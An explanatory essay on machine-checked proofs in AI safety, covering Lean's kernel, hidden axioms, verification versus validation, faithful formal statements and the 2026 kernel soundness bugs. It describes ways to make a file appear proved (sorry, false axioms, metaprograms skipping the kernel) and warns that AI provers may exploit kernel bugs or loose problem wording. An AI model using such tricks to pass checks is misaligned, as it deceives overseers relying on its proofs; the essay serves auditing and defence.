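# Machine-Checked Proofs and Modeling Assumptions in AI Safety

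## What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks proofs. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean, one such program, at Microsoft Research in 2013; Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check theorems. Engineers use them to check that software, hardware or a network protocol meets its specification, the formal definition of correct or safe behavior. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, draws no sharp line between the two uses, because once an engineer has described a system in mathematical terms, showing that it is correct means proving a theorem.

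Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that developers use powerful neural networks to write formally verified code and then run that code instead of the networks. Guaranteed safe AI is a more ambitious family of proposals. It aims for quantitative safety guarantees by combining a world model (a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier.

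When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked that the conclusion follows from the written definitions and premises. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that when a language model writes the proof, nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, because it is enough to trust the checker. But Lean cannot check whether the definitions and premises describe any AI system, so its acceptance of a proof does not establish that the conclusion is true of one.

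### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A small example is modus ponens, the rule that if P implies Q, and P holds, then Q holds. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give a proof in one step. With the types of its inputs written out, it reads:

```
theorem mp (P Q : Prop) : (P → Q) → P → Q :=
  fun (f : P → Q) (p : P) => f p
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement, and the part after it is the proof. P and Q are arbitrary propositions, and the arrow means "implies". In larger cases, the formal statement includes every definition that the theorem uses, directly or through other definitions.

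Programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as whole number or text. Lean treats a proposition as a type too, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. A proof of P → Q is then a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. The proof above takes two inputs, `f` (a proof that P implies Q) and `p` (a proof of P), and applies `f` to `p`.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each proof. On this one it works roughly as follows.

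1. It records the types of the two inputs: `f` has type P → Q, and `p` has type P.
2. It comes to `f p`. The function `f` needs a proof of P, and `p` is one, so the result is a proof of Q.
3. It works out the type of the whole expression. A function that takes a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, and returns a proof of Q, has type (P → Q) → P → Q.
4. It compares this type with the statement. The two agree, so it accepts.

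If the proof had ended in `p` instead of `f p`, the type in step 3 would have been (P → Q) → P → P, and the comparison would have failed.

The kernel checks long proofs the same way, by inferring types and comparing them. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes one such formal proof, of a theorem in probability, that runs to more than 43,000 lines. The idea of checking proofs mechanically is older than Lean. A formal derivation is a series of lines, and as *Gödel for Goldilocks* (2014) explains, a program can check in finite time that each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Lean stores the proof object instead of the full list of lines because a checker can reconstruct the derivation from the object.

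Few people write these objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof and build the object, or they leave the work to an AI model. Neither has to be reliable. A buggy tactic produces a bad object and the kernel rejects it. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, which is small enough for people to audit, and *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, gives this as the purpose of the design. Rocq has the same division between a small checker and a large, untrusted apparatus for finding proofs. (Small does not mean perfect: AI-driven testing turned up errors in Lean's kernel in 2026, and Lean's developers fixed them.)

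### Every theorem is a conditional

In the modus ponens proof, `f` and `p` are the hypotheses, the stated conditions under which the theorem's conclusion holds. The Lean community's *Propositional Logic in Lean* notes that every hypothesis in Lean has a label. Anyone applying the theorem to a case must supply a proof of each hypothesis.

A theorem with hypotheses A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C has the form "if A₁, A₂, …, and Aₙ, then C", written in Lean as A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ → C. The kernel checks the proof of this whole implication, but it does not check whether the hypotheses are true.

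Even a theorem with no stated hypotheses is conditional. It depends on the rules of the logic and often on axioms, which are statements the proof assistant accepts without proof. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) explains that in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, a reader who believes the axioms and believes the checking program is correct should believe the theorem.

Lean comes with three standard mathematical axioms. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one picks an element from any nonempty type, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, for example to build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. Users can add other axioms, including false ones. In an example from Lean's reference manual, a user declares a false proposition as an axiom, and Lean then accepts a one-line proof that 2 = 5. Lean cannot determine whether a new axiom is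 consistent with the rest, but it can list every axiom that a proof uses, directly or through other theorems.

An assumption written as a hypothesis appears in the theorem's statement, where any reader will see it. If it is declared as an axiom instead, it is missing from the statement, and a reader has to use Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on. An engineer who declared "the sensors never fail" as an axiom could prove a safety theorem that looked unconditional but depended on the sensors just as much as if it had stated this as a hypothesis.

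The kernel establishes that an argument is valid, meaning that its premises could not all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, and Lean would accept it. If the premises are named `h1` and `h2`, the proof is `fun x t => h2 x (h1 x t)`. It takes any object `x` and a proof `t` that `x` is a toaster, uses `h1` to show that `x` is made of gold, then uses `h2` to show that `x` is a time-travel device.

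The toaster argument is flawed because its premises are false. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Logicians also use "sound" for a proof system that derives only what it should, and computer scientists use it for a checker that accepts only what it should. Because the word has several meanings, "valid, with true premises" is a safer phrase for arguments.

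### A tank that never overflows

A water tank is safe while its level x is at most 10. Each minute a controller measures the level. If x ≤ 8 it adds 1 unit of water, and otherwise it removes 1. Rain, leaks and other influences add a disturbance d, which is between −1 and 1, inclusive. The claim is that if the level starts at or below 10, it never rises above 10.

In Lean, with a definition of "safe" and the claim as a theorem, the statement could read:

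```
def Safe (level : ℝ) : Prop := level ≤ 10

theorem tank_safe (x d : ℕ → ℝ)
    (start : Safe (x 0))
    (dist  : ∀ t, |d t| ≤ 1)
    (low   : ∀ t, x t ≤ 8 → x (t + 1) = x t + 1 + d t)
    (high  : ∀ t, 8 < x t → x (t + 1) = x t - 1 + d t) :
    ∀ t, Safe (x t)
```

Here `x t` is the level after t minutes, `d t` is the disturbance during the next minute, and ∀ means "for every". The four hypotheses are labelled, and the conclusion is on the last line.

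The proof goes by induction. The level is at most 10 at minute 0, because `start` is a hypothesis. Now suppose that the level is at most 10 at some minute t. There are two cases:

- If x ≤ 8, the controller adds 1 and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the next level is at most 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.
- If 8 < x ≤ 10, the controller removes 1 and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the next level is at most 10 − 1 + 1 = 10.

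Either way the level is at most 10 at minute t + 1. By induction it is at most 10 at every minute.

These two sums cover every possible run of the tank, however long, which watching a real tank could never do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe this as the usual shape of a safety proof. The prover finds an invariant, a property that holds in every initial state, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. The tank's invariant, x ≤ 10, is also its safety limit, so it rules out a violation without further proof. Freer and Subramanian use a similar method to prove a property of access-control software. Their function reads a list of "allow" and "deny" decisions, and they prove by induction on the list that a single "deny" makes the outcome "deny".

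Line by line, the tank argument divides like this:

| Line | Status |
|---|---|
| The level starts at 10 or below | Assumed (`start`) |
| The disturbance never exceeds 1 in size | Assumed (`dist`) |
| At 8 or below, the next level is x + 1 + d | Assumed (`low`) |
| Above 8, the next level is x − 1 + d | Assumed (`high`) |
| "Safe" means a level of at most 10 | Chosen, as a definition |
| From x ≤ 8, the next level is at most 10 | Checked |
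| From 8 < x ≤ 10, the next level is at most 10 | Checked |
| The two cases leave out no level up to 10 | Checked |
| The level is therefore at most 10 at every minute | Checked, given the lines above |
| `x t` is the water level in an actual tank | Nowhere in the file |

Suppose a storm adds 2 units in one minute while the level is at 8. The level rises to 8 + 1 + 2 = 11 and the tank overflows. The theorem is still valid because it applies only to tanks that satisfy `dist`, and this one does not.

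Engineers call the two jobs in the table verification and validation. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, while validation is the work of checking whether it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. NASA's systems engineering handbook expresses the distinction as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" NASA counts tests, inspections and analysis as verification, whereas in work with proof assistants the word usually means proof. Validation means much the same in both. For the tank, someone would have to measure the rain and the leaks over a few years, confirm that the pump moves 1 unit a minute, compare the gauge with the actual water level, and consider whether 10 was the right limit. This yields evidence of varying strength. For example, a ten-year record of disturbances below 1 is good support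 for `dist` but does not prove it.

People apply the word "verified" to a proof and then take it as praise for the product. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three questions that the phrase "the proof has been verified" conflates: whether the derivation is valid, whether the formal statement means what the informal question meant, and whether the result matters. A kernel checks only whether the derivation is valid. Lean's manual draws nearly the same distinction, between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means.

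### What a safety proof leaves open

Kang and Kim argue that a proof guarantees the safety of a deployed system only under four conditions, none of which the proof establishes: a sound checker, a consistent theory, adequate definitions, and an adequate link between the model and the deployed system. These conditions make up a large part of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish.

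The checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only valid derivations in the theory it implements. Because the checker is itself a program, soundness is a claim about every possible input. An unsound checker might accept a "proof" of `tank_safe` that skipped the case above 8.

**The theory must be consistent.** Its axioms and rules must not prove both a statement and its negation. Kang and Kim study safety claims which say that no input and no number of steps ever leads to a violation, and they show that any such claim proved in a consistent theory is true. Their argument carries over to the tank if its levels and disturbances are fractions. Suppose the theory proves the tank theorem but the theorem is false. Then some starting level and some finite list of permitted disturbances take the tank above 10. That run can be calculated with ordinary arithmetic, so the theory can also prove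 that the tank overflows and hence that the theorem is false, which makes the theory inconsistent.

Consistency is still an assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Kang and Kim still regard this as a good trade, because each new system brings a new safety claim that nobody has studied, while the theory's consistency is one claim, common to every proof in it, that logicians have examined for a century.

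**Adequate definitions.** The formal specification has to mean what people mean by "safe". `Safe` is a fair definition for someone worried about floods, but it is useless for someone worried about the tank running dry, since an empty tank satisfies it. The people who read the statement have to judge whether its definitions are adequate, and this is where mistranslated theorems slip through. Their task is much shorter than checking the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that runs to hundreds of pages.

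**An adequate link from model to deployed system.** Someone has to specify what each symbol stands for in the world, and the model must allow everything the deployed system can do. Kang and Kim call the set of correspondences a schema. A single correspondence, such as "`x t` is the depth of water in this tank at minute t", is a bridging assumption. The hypotheses about the tank are also part of the link, since the real pump could stick or a storm could add 2 units, and the model allows neither. No derivation can expose a bad link, because within the formal system the link is only a definition. People have to compare the model with the tank to find the error. The same holds for software that engineers write in another language and translate into Lean. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, any assumptions about how the translation relates to the original program become part of the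 trusted base.

Lean's manual lists what remains assumed after the strictest check it describes, including the soundness of the logic, the kernel's implementation of that logic, the absence of human error in the statement, and some supporting software. The list matches three of Kang and Kim's conditions fairly well. It omits the link to a deployed system, which makes sense for a manual on validating proofs.

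Kang and Kim also say that proofs can share everything except the link. This is clearly right for the checker and the theory, but it seems too generous for definitions. Number theorists share a definition of "prime" that thousands of people have used, but a safety proof usually needs a specification written for the system at hand, as with `Safe` above, and few people have read a new definition. It is more realistic to expect each safety proof to need new work on two of the four conditions, the definitions and the link.

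The kernel's verdict reflects none of this work. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes software that labels an AI system's claim "VERIFIED" only if Lean's kernel accepts the accompanying file and a separate audit of its axioms succeeds. The label guarantees that the claim derives from a real tool call and that every accepted proof step is type-correct. This usefully rules out invented tool results, but both guarantees would still hold if the tool returned a wrong figure, so "VERIFIED" does not mean that the claim is true.

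Renaming `x` to `harm`, `Safe` to `Aligned` and `tank_safe` to `agent_stays_aligned`, with no other changes, turns the tank file into an AI safety theorem. The kernel still accepts the file, because names don't affect the check and it is checking the same two sums as before. (The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who say they have proved something, warns that a statement called `TheRiemannHypothesis` may not be the Riemann hypothesis.) The theorem now appears to show that an AI agent's harm never exceeds a safe limit. To believe that of a real agent, a reader would need grounds for thinking that its harm is a single number, that the number changes by fixed amounts plus a disturbance of at most 1, that the agent reverses course above 8, and that 10 is tolerable.

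## Trusting the checker and the axioms

Suppose an AI agent returns a file containing `tank_safe` and reports that the file builds. A file builds when Lean processes it without finding errors, which can happen even if the kernel has not accepted a complete proof of the theorem.

The simplest trick is to write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should go. Lean gives a warning instead of an error, so that people can leave gaps while they work on something else. `sorry` uses the axiom `sorryAx`, which yields a "proof" of any statement.

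Adding an axiom openly has the same effect, as in the one-line proof that 2 = 5. Some tactics also add axioms. For example, `native_decide` compiles and runs a calculation and adds an axiom that makes Lean trust the result. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) warns that a dishonest author can subvert this with a Lean feature that swaps in different code at run time.

An author can also bypass the kernel. Lean files may contain metaprograms (such as tactics), which run while Lean builds the file and generate definitions and proofs. A metaprogram can add a theorem to Lean's accepted declarations without sending it to the kernel.

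Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates such tricks with seven tiny files that all build successfully. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six misleading files, and running the declarations through the kernel again exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel check. The other three change what the symbols mean and then prove something true, so they pass every automatic check, including a second kernel, and can be caught only by someone who reads the definitions.

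### Auditing a proof

If the command `#print axioms tank_safe` lists `sorryAx`, the proof has a gap. Any other axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones needs an explanation.

A theorem's axiom list can change with the version of Lean, even when the file stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-theorem file whose list has two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because a supporting fact in Lean's library now has a different proof. The change is harmless, since the theorem means the same as before and the extra axiom is standard, but anyone who publishes an axiom list should state the version of Lean.

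An axiom list is no help against a theorem that skipped the kernel. For that, and for other tricks by authors who may be dishonest, there are two main tools, SafeVerify and the newer Comparator. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` as its proof. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof.
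2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what any code in them can do to the computer, and exports the resulting declarations.
3. It checks that everything the statement uses is the same in both files. A solution that redefined `Safe` so that every water level counted as safe would fail here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list.
5. It runs the whole solution through the kernel again. The user can also have it run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

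The user has to write the permitted list before seeing the proof. Kang and Kim make the general point that if people could choose the formal system after the statement, they could choose one that proves it, so every statement would be trivially provable.

Comparator's guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, the sandbox works, and the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could let it tamper with the challenge. The kernel must also be correct. If the user turns on nanoda, a second kernel, at least one of the two must be correct.

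Adamczewski needed this kind of protection because he was testing language models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, and the models had full access to their own copy of Lean. A model could have altered Lean or the file that stated the conjecture. So he let only the proof's source code leave the model's container (an isolated computing environment). A second container compiled it with a clean copy of Lean, and a third ran SafeVerify, which replays every declaration through a fresh kernel and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. None of the three containers had network access.

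SafeVerify accepted solutions to 147 conjectures from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Adamczewski rechecked that model's submissions with Comparator, the total fell to 144. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

Few readers who are told that Lean checked a large proof could repeat the check, because it takes powerful hardware. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes trying to compile the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's computer quickly ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

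### The kernel bugs of 2026

Replaying a proof is only as reliable as the kernel that replays it. In 2026, people found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel that let it accept a proof of `False`, a proposition that has no valid proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so each bug made it possible to "prove" anything.

In January, Hanson (2026) posted a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. Hanson's metaprogram stored a negative number where the kernel expected a natural number. The kernel then calculated that this number was neither greater than a large number nor less than or equal to it, and the theorem followed from the contradiction.

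Five more bugs came to light in the summer:

| Fixed in | What went wrong | Who found it | What still caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Stray variables in some definitions escaped the check | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | The kernel failed to check some inputs to data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
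| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Whether two expressions counted as equal depended on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | The kernel treated some malformed expressions as ordinary data | Selsam, with internal models | Probably lean4lean, another kernel, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

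According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug that Hulin found was of limited concern because exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The last three fixes in the table also went into version 4.34.0 in September. According to that version's release notes (Lean, 2026), triggering any of these three bugs requires deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to a team that builds only its own code.

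Kumar's bug attracted the most attention because he used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) notes that Lean reported that the file depended on no axioms. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

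De Moura (2026) explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Some data types contain themselves inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original type had an input that its data did not use, the auxiliary type omitted that input and the kernel did not check it. Kumar's proof had a malformed expression in such an input. Nanoda did check the input, but an older version accepted the expression because of an unrelated bug. The proof therefore relied on a different bug in each kernel, and Comparator's assumption that one of the two is correct was false. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

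The postmortem identifies no existing proof, apart from Kumar's, that relied on the bug. De Moura gives a good reason to expect few or no others. Lean rejects the malformed expression when it processes ordinary source code, so only a metaprogram that sends a declaration straight to the kernel can trigger the bug. This argument is based on how the bug works, not on a survey of old proofs. Brossard, who used the bug to prove that 0 = 1 at Lean's strictest checking setting, recommends that organizations with security-critical proofs recheck them on a patched kernel. This seems worth doing because it takes little work compared with writing the proofs.

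Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that a second kernel adds much. Writing two days after the Collatz fix, he said that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He blames designs like Lean's for putting too much into the kernel, though he adds that Isabelle, which is designed differently, has had soundness bugs too. Nanoda would have stopped most of the exploits in the table, and de Moura reports that it also caught every one of a further batch of kernel mistakes that Selsam found in late July. This evidence only partly answers Paulson. People wrote these exploits to test the kernel, so they don't show a second kernel protecting someone who was relying on a false theorem.

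Errors outside the kernel can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical short proof. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. A bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine con-leche, so there is also a Rust version, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The scheme's main weakness is that, according to de Moura, the current method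 of using external kernels can't cope with the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

If an honest author's proof passes the kernel, that is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises. AI-written proofs deserve more suspicion, because a model rewarded for passing the checker may find a kernel bug before it finds a proof. In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura expects more cases like Kumar's: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." A safety proof from an AI system should go through Comparator and several up-to-date kernels, as if an adversary had written it.

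### Why no theory vouches for itself

Con-leche's proof of consistency assumes that set theory is itself consistent. It shows that every collection of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is an interpretation that makes them all true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this sort unavoidable. For a consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check, the reasoning is roughly as follows.

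1. Numbers can encode statements and proofs, so T can express claims about its own proofs. One of these is "T has no proof of 0 = 1", which amounts to "T is consistent".
2. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "T has no proof of G".
3. Suppose T proved G. Then T could also verify that proof and so prove "T has a proof of G", which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
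4. T can carry out step 3 itself. It therefore proves "if T is consistent, then T has no proof of G", which is equivalent to "if T is consistent, then G".
5. If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G. By step 3, it would then be inconsistent.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

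People who use proof assistants don't worry much about this, because logicians have examined the standard axioms for so long. The 2026 bugs were programming mistakes. De Moura stresses that Kumar's bug was an implementation error and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". There is also a reassuring precedent. After Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege in 1902 that Frege's axioms for arithmetic led to a contradiction, mathematicians replaced the axioms and kept the arithmetic.

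Axioms and hypotheses written for a single project are much more likely to be inconsistent, since few people have examined them. Suppose an engineer adds a hypothesis to `tank_safe` that a storm brings 2 units of water in some minute, but forgets to remove `dist`, which limits the disturbance to 1. These hypotheses contradict each other, so Lean would accept a proof that the tank never overflows and also a proof that it always does. Both theorems would be vacuous, because no tank satisfies their hypotheses.

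### Gödel's ontological argument

Even Gödel wrote down inconsistent axioms. In notes from 1970, he argued that God, defined as a being with every "positive" property, necessarily exists. Philosophers discussed the argument for decades without noticing that its axioms and definitions contradict each other. The computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated it into a formal language and ran automated theorem provers on it. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), they report that one of the provers, Leo-II, found the contradiction in 2013.

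The trouble comes from Gödel's definition of an essence. He called a property an essence of a thing if having that property necessarily implies having every property that the thing has. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so it is vacuously true that anything with this property would have every other property as well. Being different from itself is therefore an essence of everything under Gödel's definition.

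Gödel also defined a thing as having necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. So if anything had necessary existence, something would have to be different from itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence. But one of Gödel's axioms makes necessary existence a positive property, and his other axioms imply that something could have any given positive property. Together they imply that something could have necessary existence, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

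A small change removes the contradiction. The logician Dana Scott had circulated a version of the argument in which a thing must have a property for that property to be its essence. Nothing is different from itself, so being different from itself can no longer be anything's essence. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used another program to find a model of Scott's axioms, which showed that the axioms were consistent, and provers confirmed that God's necessary existence follows from them.

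Formal checking exposed a flaw here that careful readers had missed, but it does not expose such flaws automatically. A kernel would have accepted Gödel's conclusion from his original axioms, since everything follows from a contradiction. Someone had to look for the contradiction, or for a model that ruled one out. A published formalization of AI alignment also contains a contradictory axiom. Finding a model can be easy. For the tank, a level that stays at 8 while leaks remove 1 unit a minute satisfies all four of the original hypotheses, so they are consistent.

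Consistent axioms can still be false. The provers also confirmed that Scott's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject at least one of the axioms. If someone doubts that necessary existence is a positive property, the computer's check gives them no new reason to believe in God.

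## Whether the formal statement says what its authors mean

Fidelity is agreement between a formal statement and the informal claim that its authors want it to express. The kernel can't check fidelity, because the informal claim is either missing from the file or included only as a comment, which Lean ignores. The problem is easiest to see in mathematics, because a theorem about numbers doesn't describe a physical system, so any gap between the claim and the formal statement comes from translating the claim into Lean.

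Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena Project, gives a two-line example. In slightly different notation, it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement lets x, y and z be any natural numbers (ℕ), which in Lean include 0. It is therefore false, since setting all three to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. The file still compiles because it only defines a proposition, which can be false. A faithful version would add the hypotheses that x, y and z are greater than 0.

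Nobody could prove Buzzard's version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose the author remembers that the numbers must be positive but also adds the hypothesis z ≤ x. Then zⁿ is at most xⁿ, which is less than xⁿ + yⁿ, so xⁿ + yⁿ can never equal zⁿ. The proof takes a few lines, and Lean would accept it under the name `FermatsLastTheorem`.

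Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean assigns values to expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and any number divided by 0 is 0. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, give a case where this does no harm. They estimate an unknown quantity θ from a measurement y = φθ by computing y/φ. When φ is 0 the estimate is 0/0, which Lean evaluates as 0 whatever θ is. The claim that the estimate always equals θ is therefore false, and it can't be proved in Lean until the author adds the hypothesis φ ≠ 0.

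The same kind of convention could ruin the tank theorem. Suppose an engineer measures water in whole units and defines a safe level as one that leaves a margin of at least 0:

```
def Safe (level : ℕ) : Prop := 0 ≤ 10 - level
```

Suppose an engineer defines a tank level as safe when the margin, 10 minus the level, is at least 0. This definition is correct on paper, but if levels are natural numbers in Lean, any subtraction that would give a negative result gives 0 instead. A level of 15 then leaves a margin of 10 − 15 = 0 and counts as safe, as does every other level. The engineer could prove the tank safe with no controller at all.

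### Lean code that leaves out the main theorem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive.

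OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company released what it had while some formalizations were incomplete. The existing code is still worth having. A sign error forced the retraction of three papers in the release, none of which had Lean code.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, criticize the whole release. They argue, as they first did in 1979, that a theorem deserves belief only after people have read it, criticized it and used it in their own work. They also name specification as one of three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. Their argument is hard to accept for the steps of a proof, which a kernel checks more reliably than a referee does. It is much more convincing for statements, because someone who understands the informal claim has to read the formal one to check that they match.

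That reading can be long. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. He also gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and all other finite groups are built from the simple ones. By the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups.

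According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. Buzzard found that the file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of these, or about a hundred printed pages, contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

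### When a proof is evidence for its statement

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group. The real Monster would still be a finite simple group but would be missing from the list, so the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could have no valid proof. Many possible mistakes in the 5,600 lines of definitions would make the statement false in this way, and Axiom's proof rules them all out unless the kernel has a bug.

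The proof does not rule out errors in the formal statement that weaken the theorem. If the definition of one of the infinite families were loose enough to include extra groups, the list would still be complete and the theorem still provable. A definition that counted every simple group as sporadic would make the theorem trivial. Axiom's theorem is probably far from trivial, since a trivial statement would not need 43 million lines. The work also followed the published proof closely enough to turn up 34 noteworthy places where the formal version had to differ.

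An open problem has no published proof to follow, and a formal proof of one can be a sign that the problem was formalized incorrectly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős intended.

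Cases like this are more common among solved problems than among problems in general, because a badly stated problem is often an easy one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 92 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It answered 11, and two of those answers exploited the omission of a condition from the study's wording. In one, the wording allowed a quantity a to be 0, which made an equation in the problem trivial. Both answers were correct for the questions as written, but the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had meant something else.

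Both answers were also counterexamples, and a disproof is especially weak evidence that a statement is faithful, because a mistake that makes a statement false prevents it from being proved but makes it easy to disprove. An AI system asked to prove or disprove Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem could correctly disprove it with x = y = z = 0. Khaitan and colleagues describe their four formalized counterexamples as their strongest evidence, because the Lean files prove every claimed property without assuming any geometry, but two of the four are the answers that exploited a missing condition.

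The evidence is therefore strongest when a known theorem has a long formal proof that follows the published proof. It is much weaker for a surprisingly short proof of an open problem, and weaker still if the system that wrote the proof also wrote the statement, since it could have settled on a statement it could prove.

### Navier–Stokes: a different proof of the same theorem

The written and formal proofs of a theorem can differ even when their main statements agree. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean formalization. The proof concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force. As *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes, most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without an outside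 force, so the usual short name for the result is imprecise.

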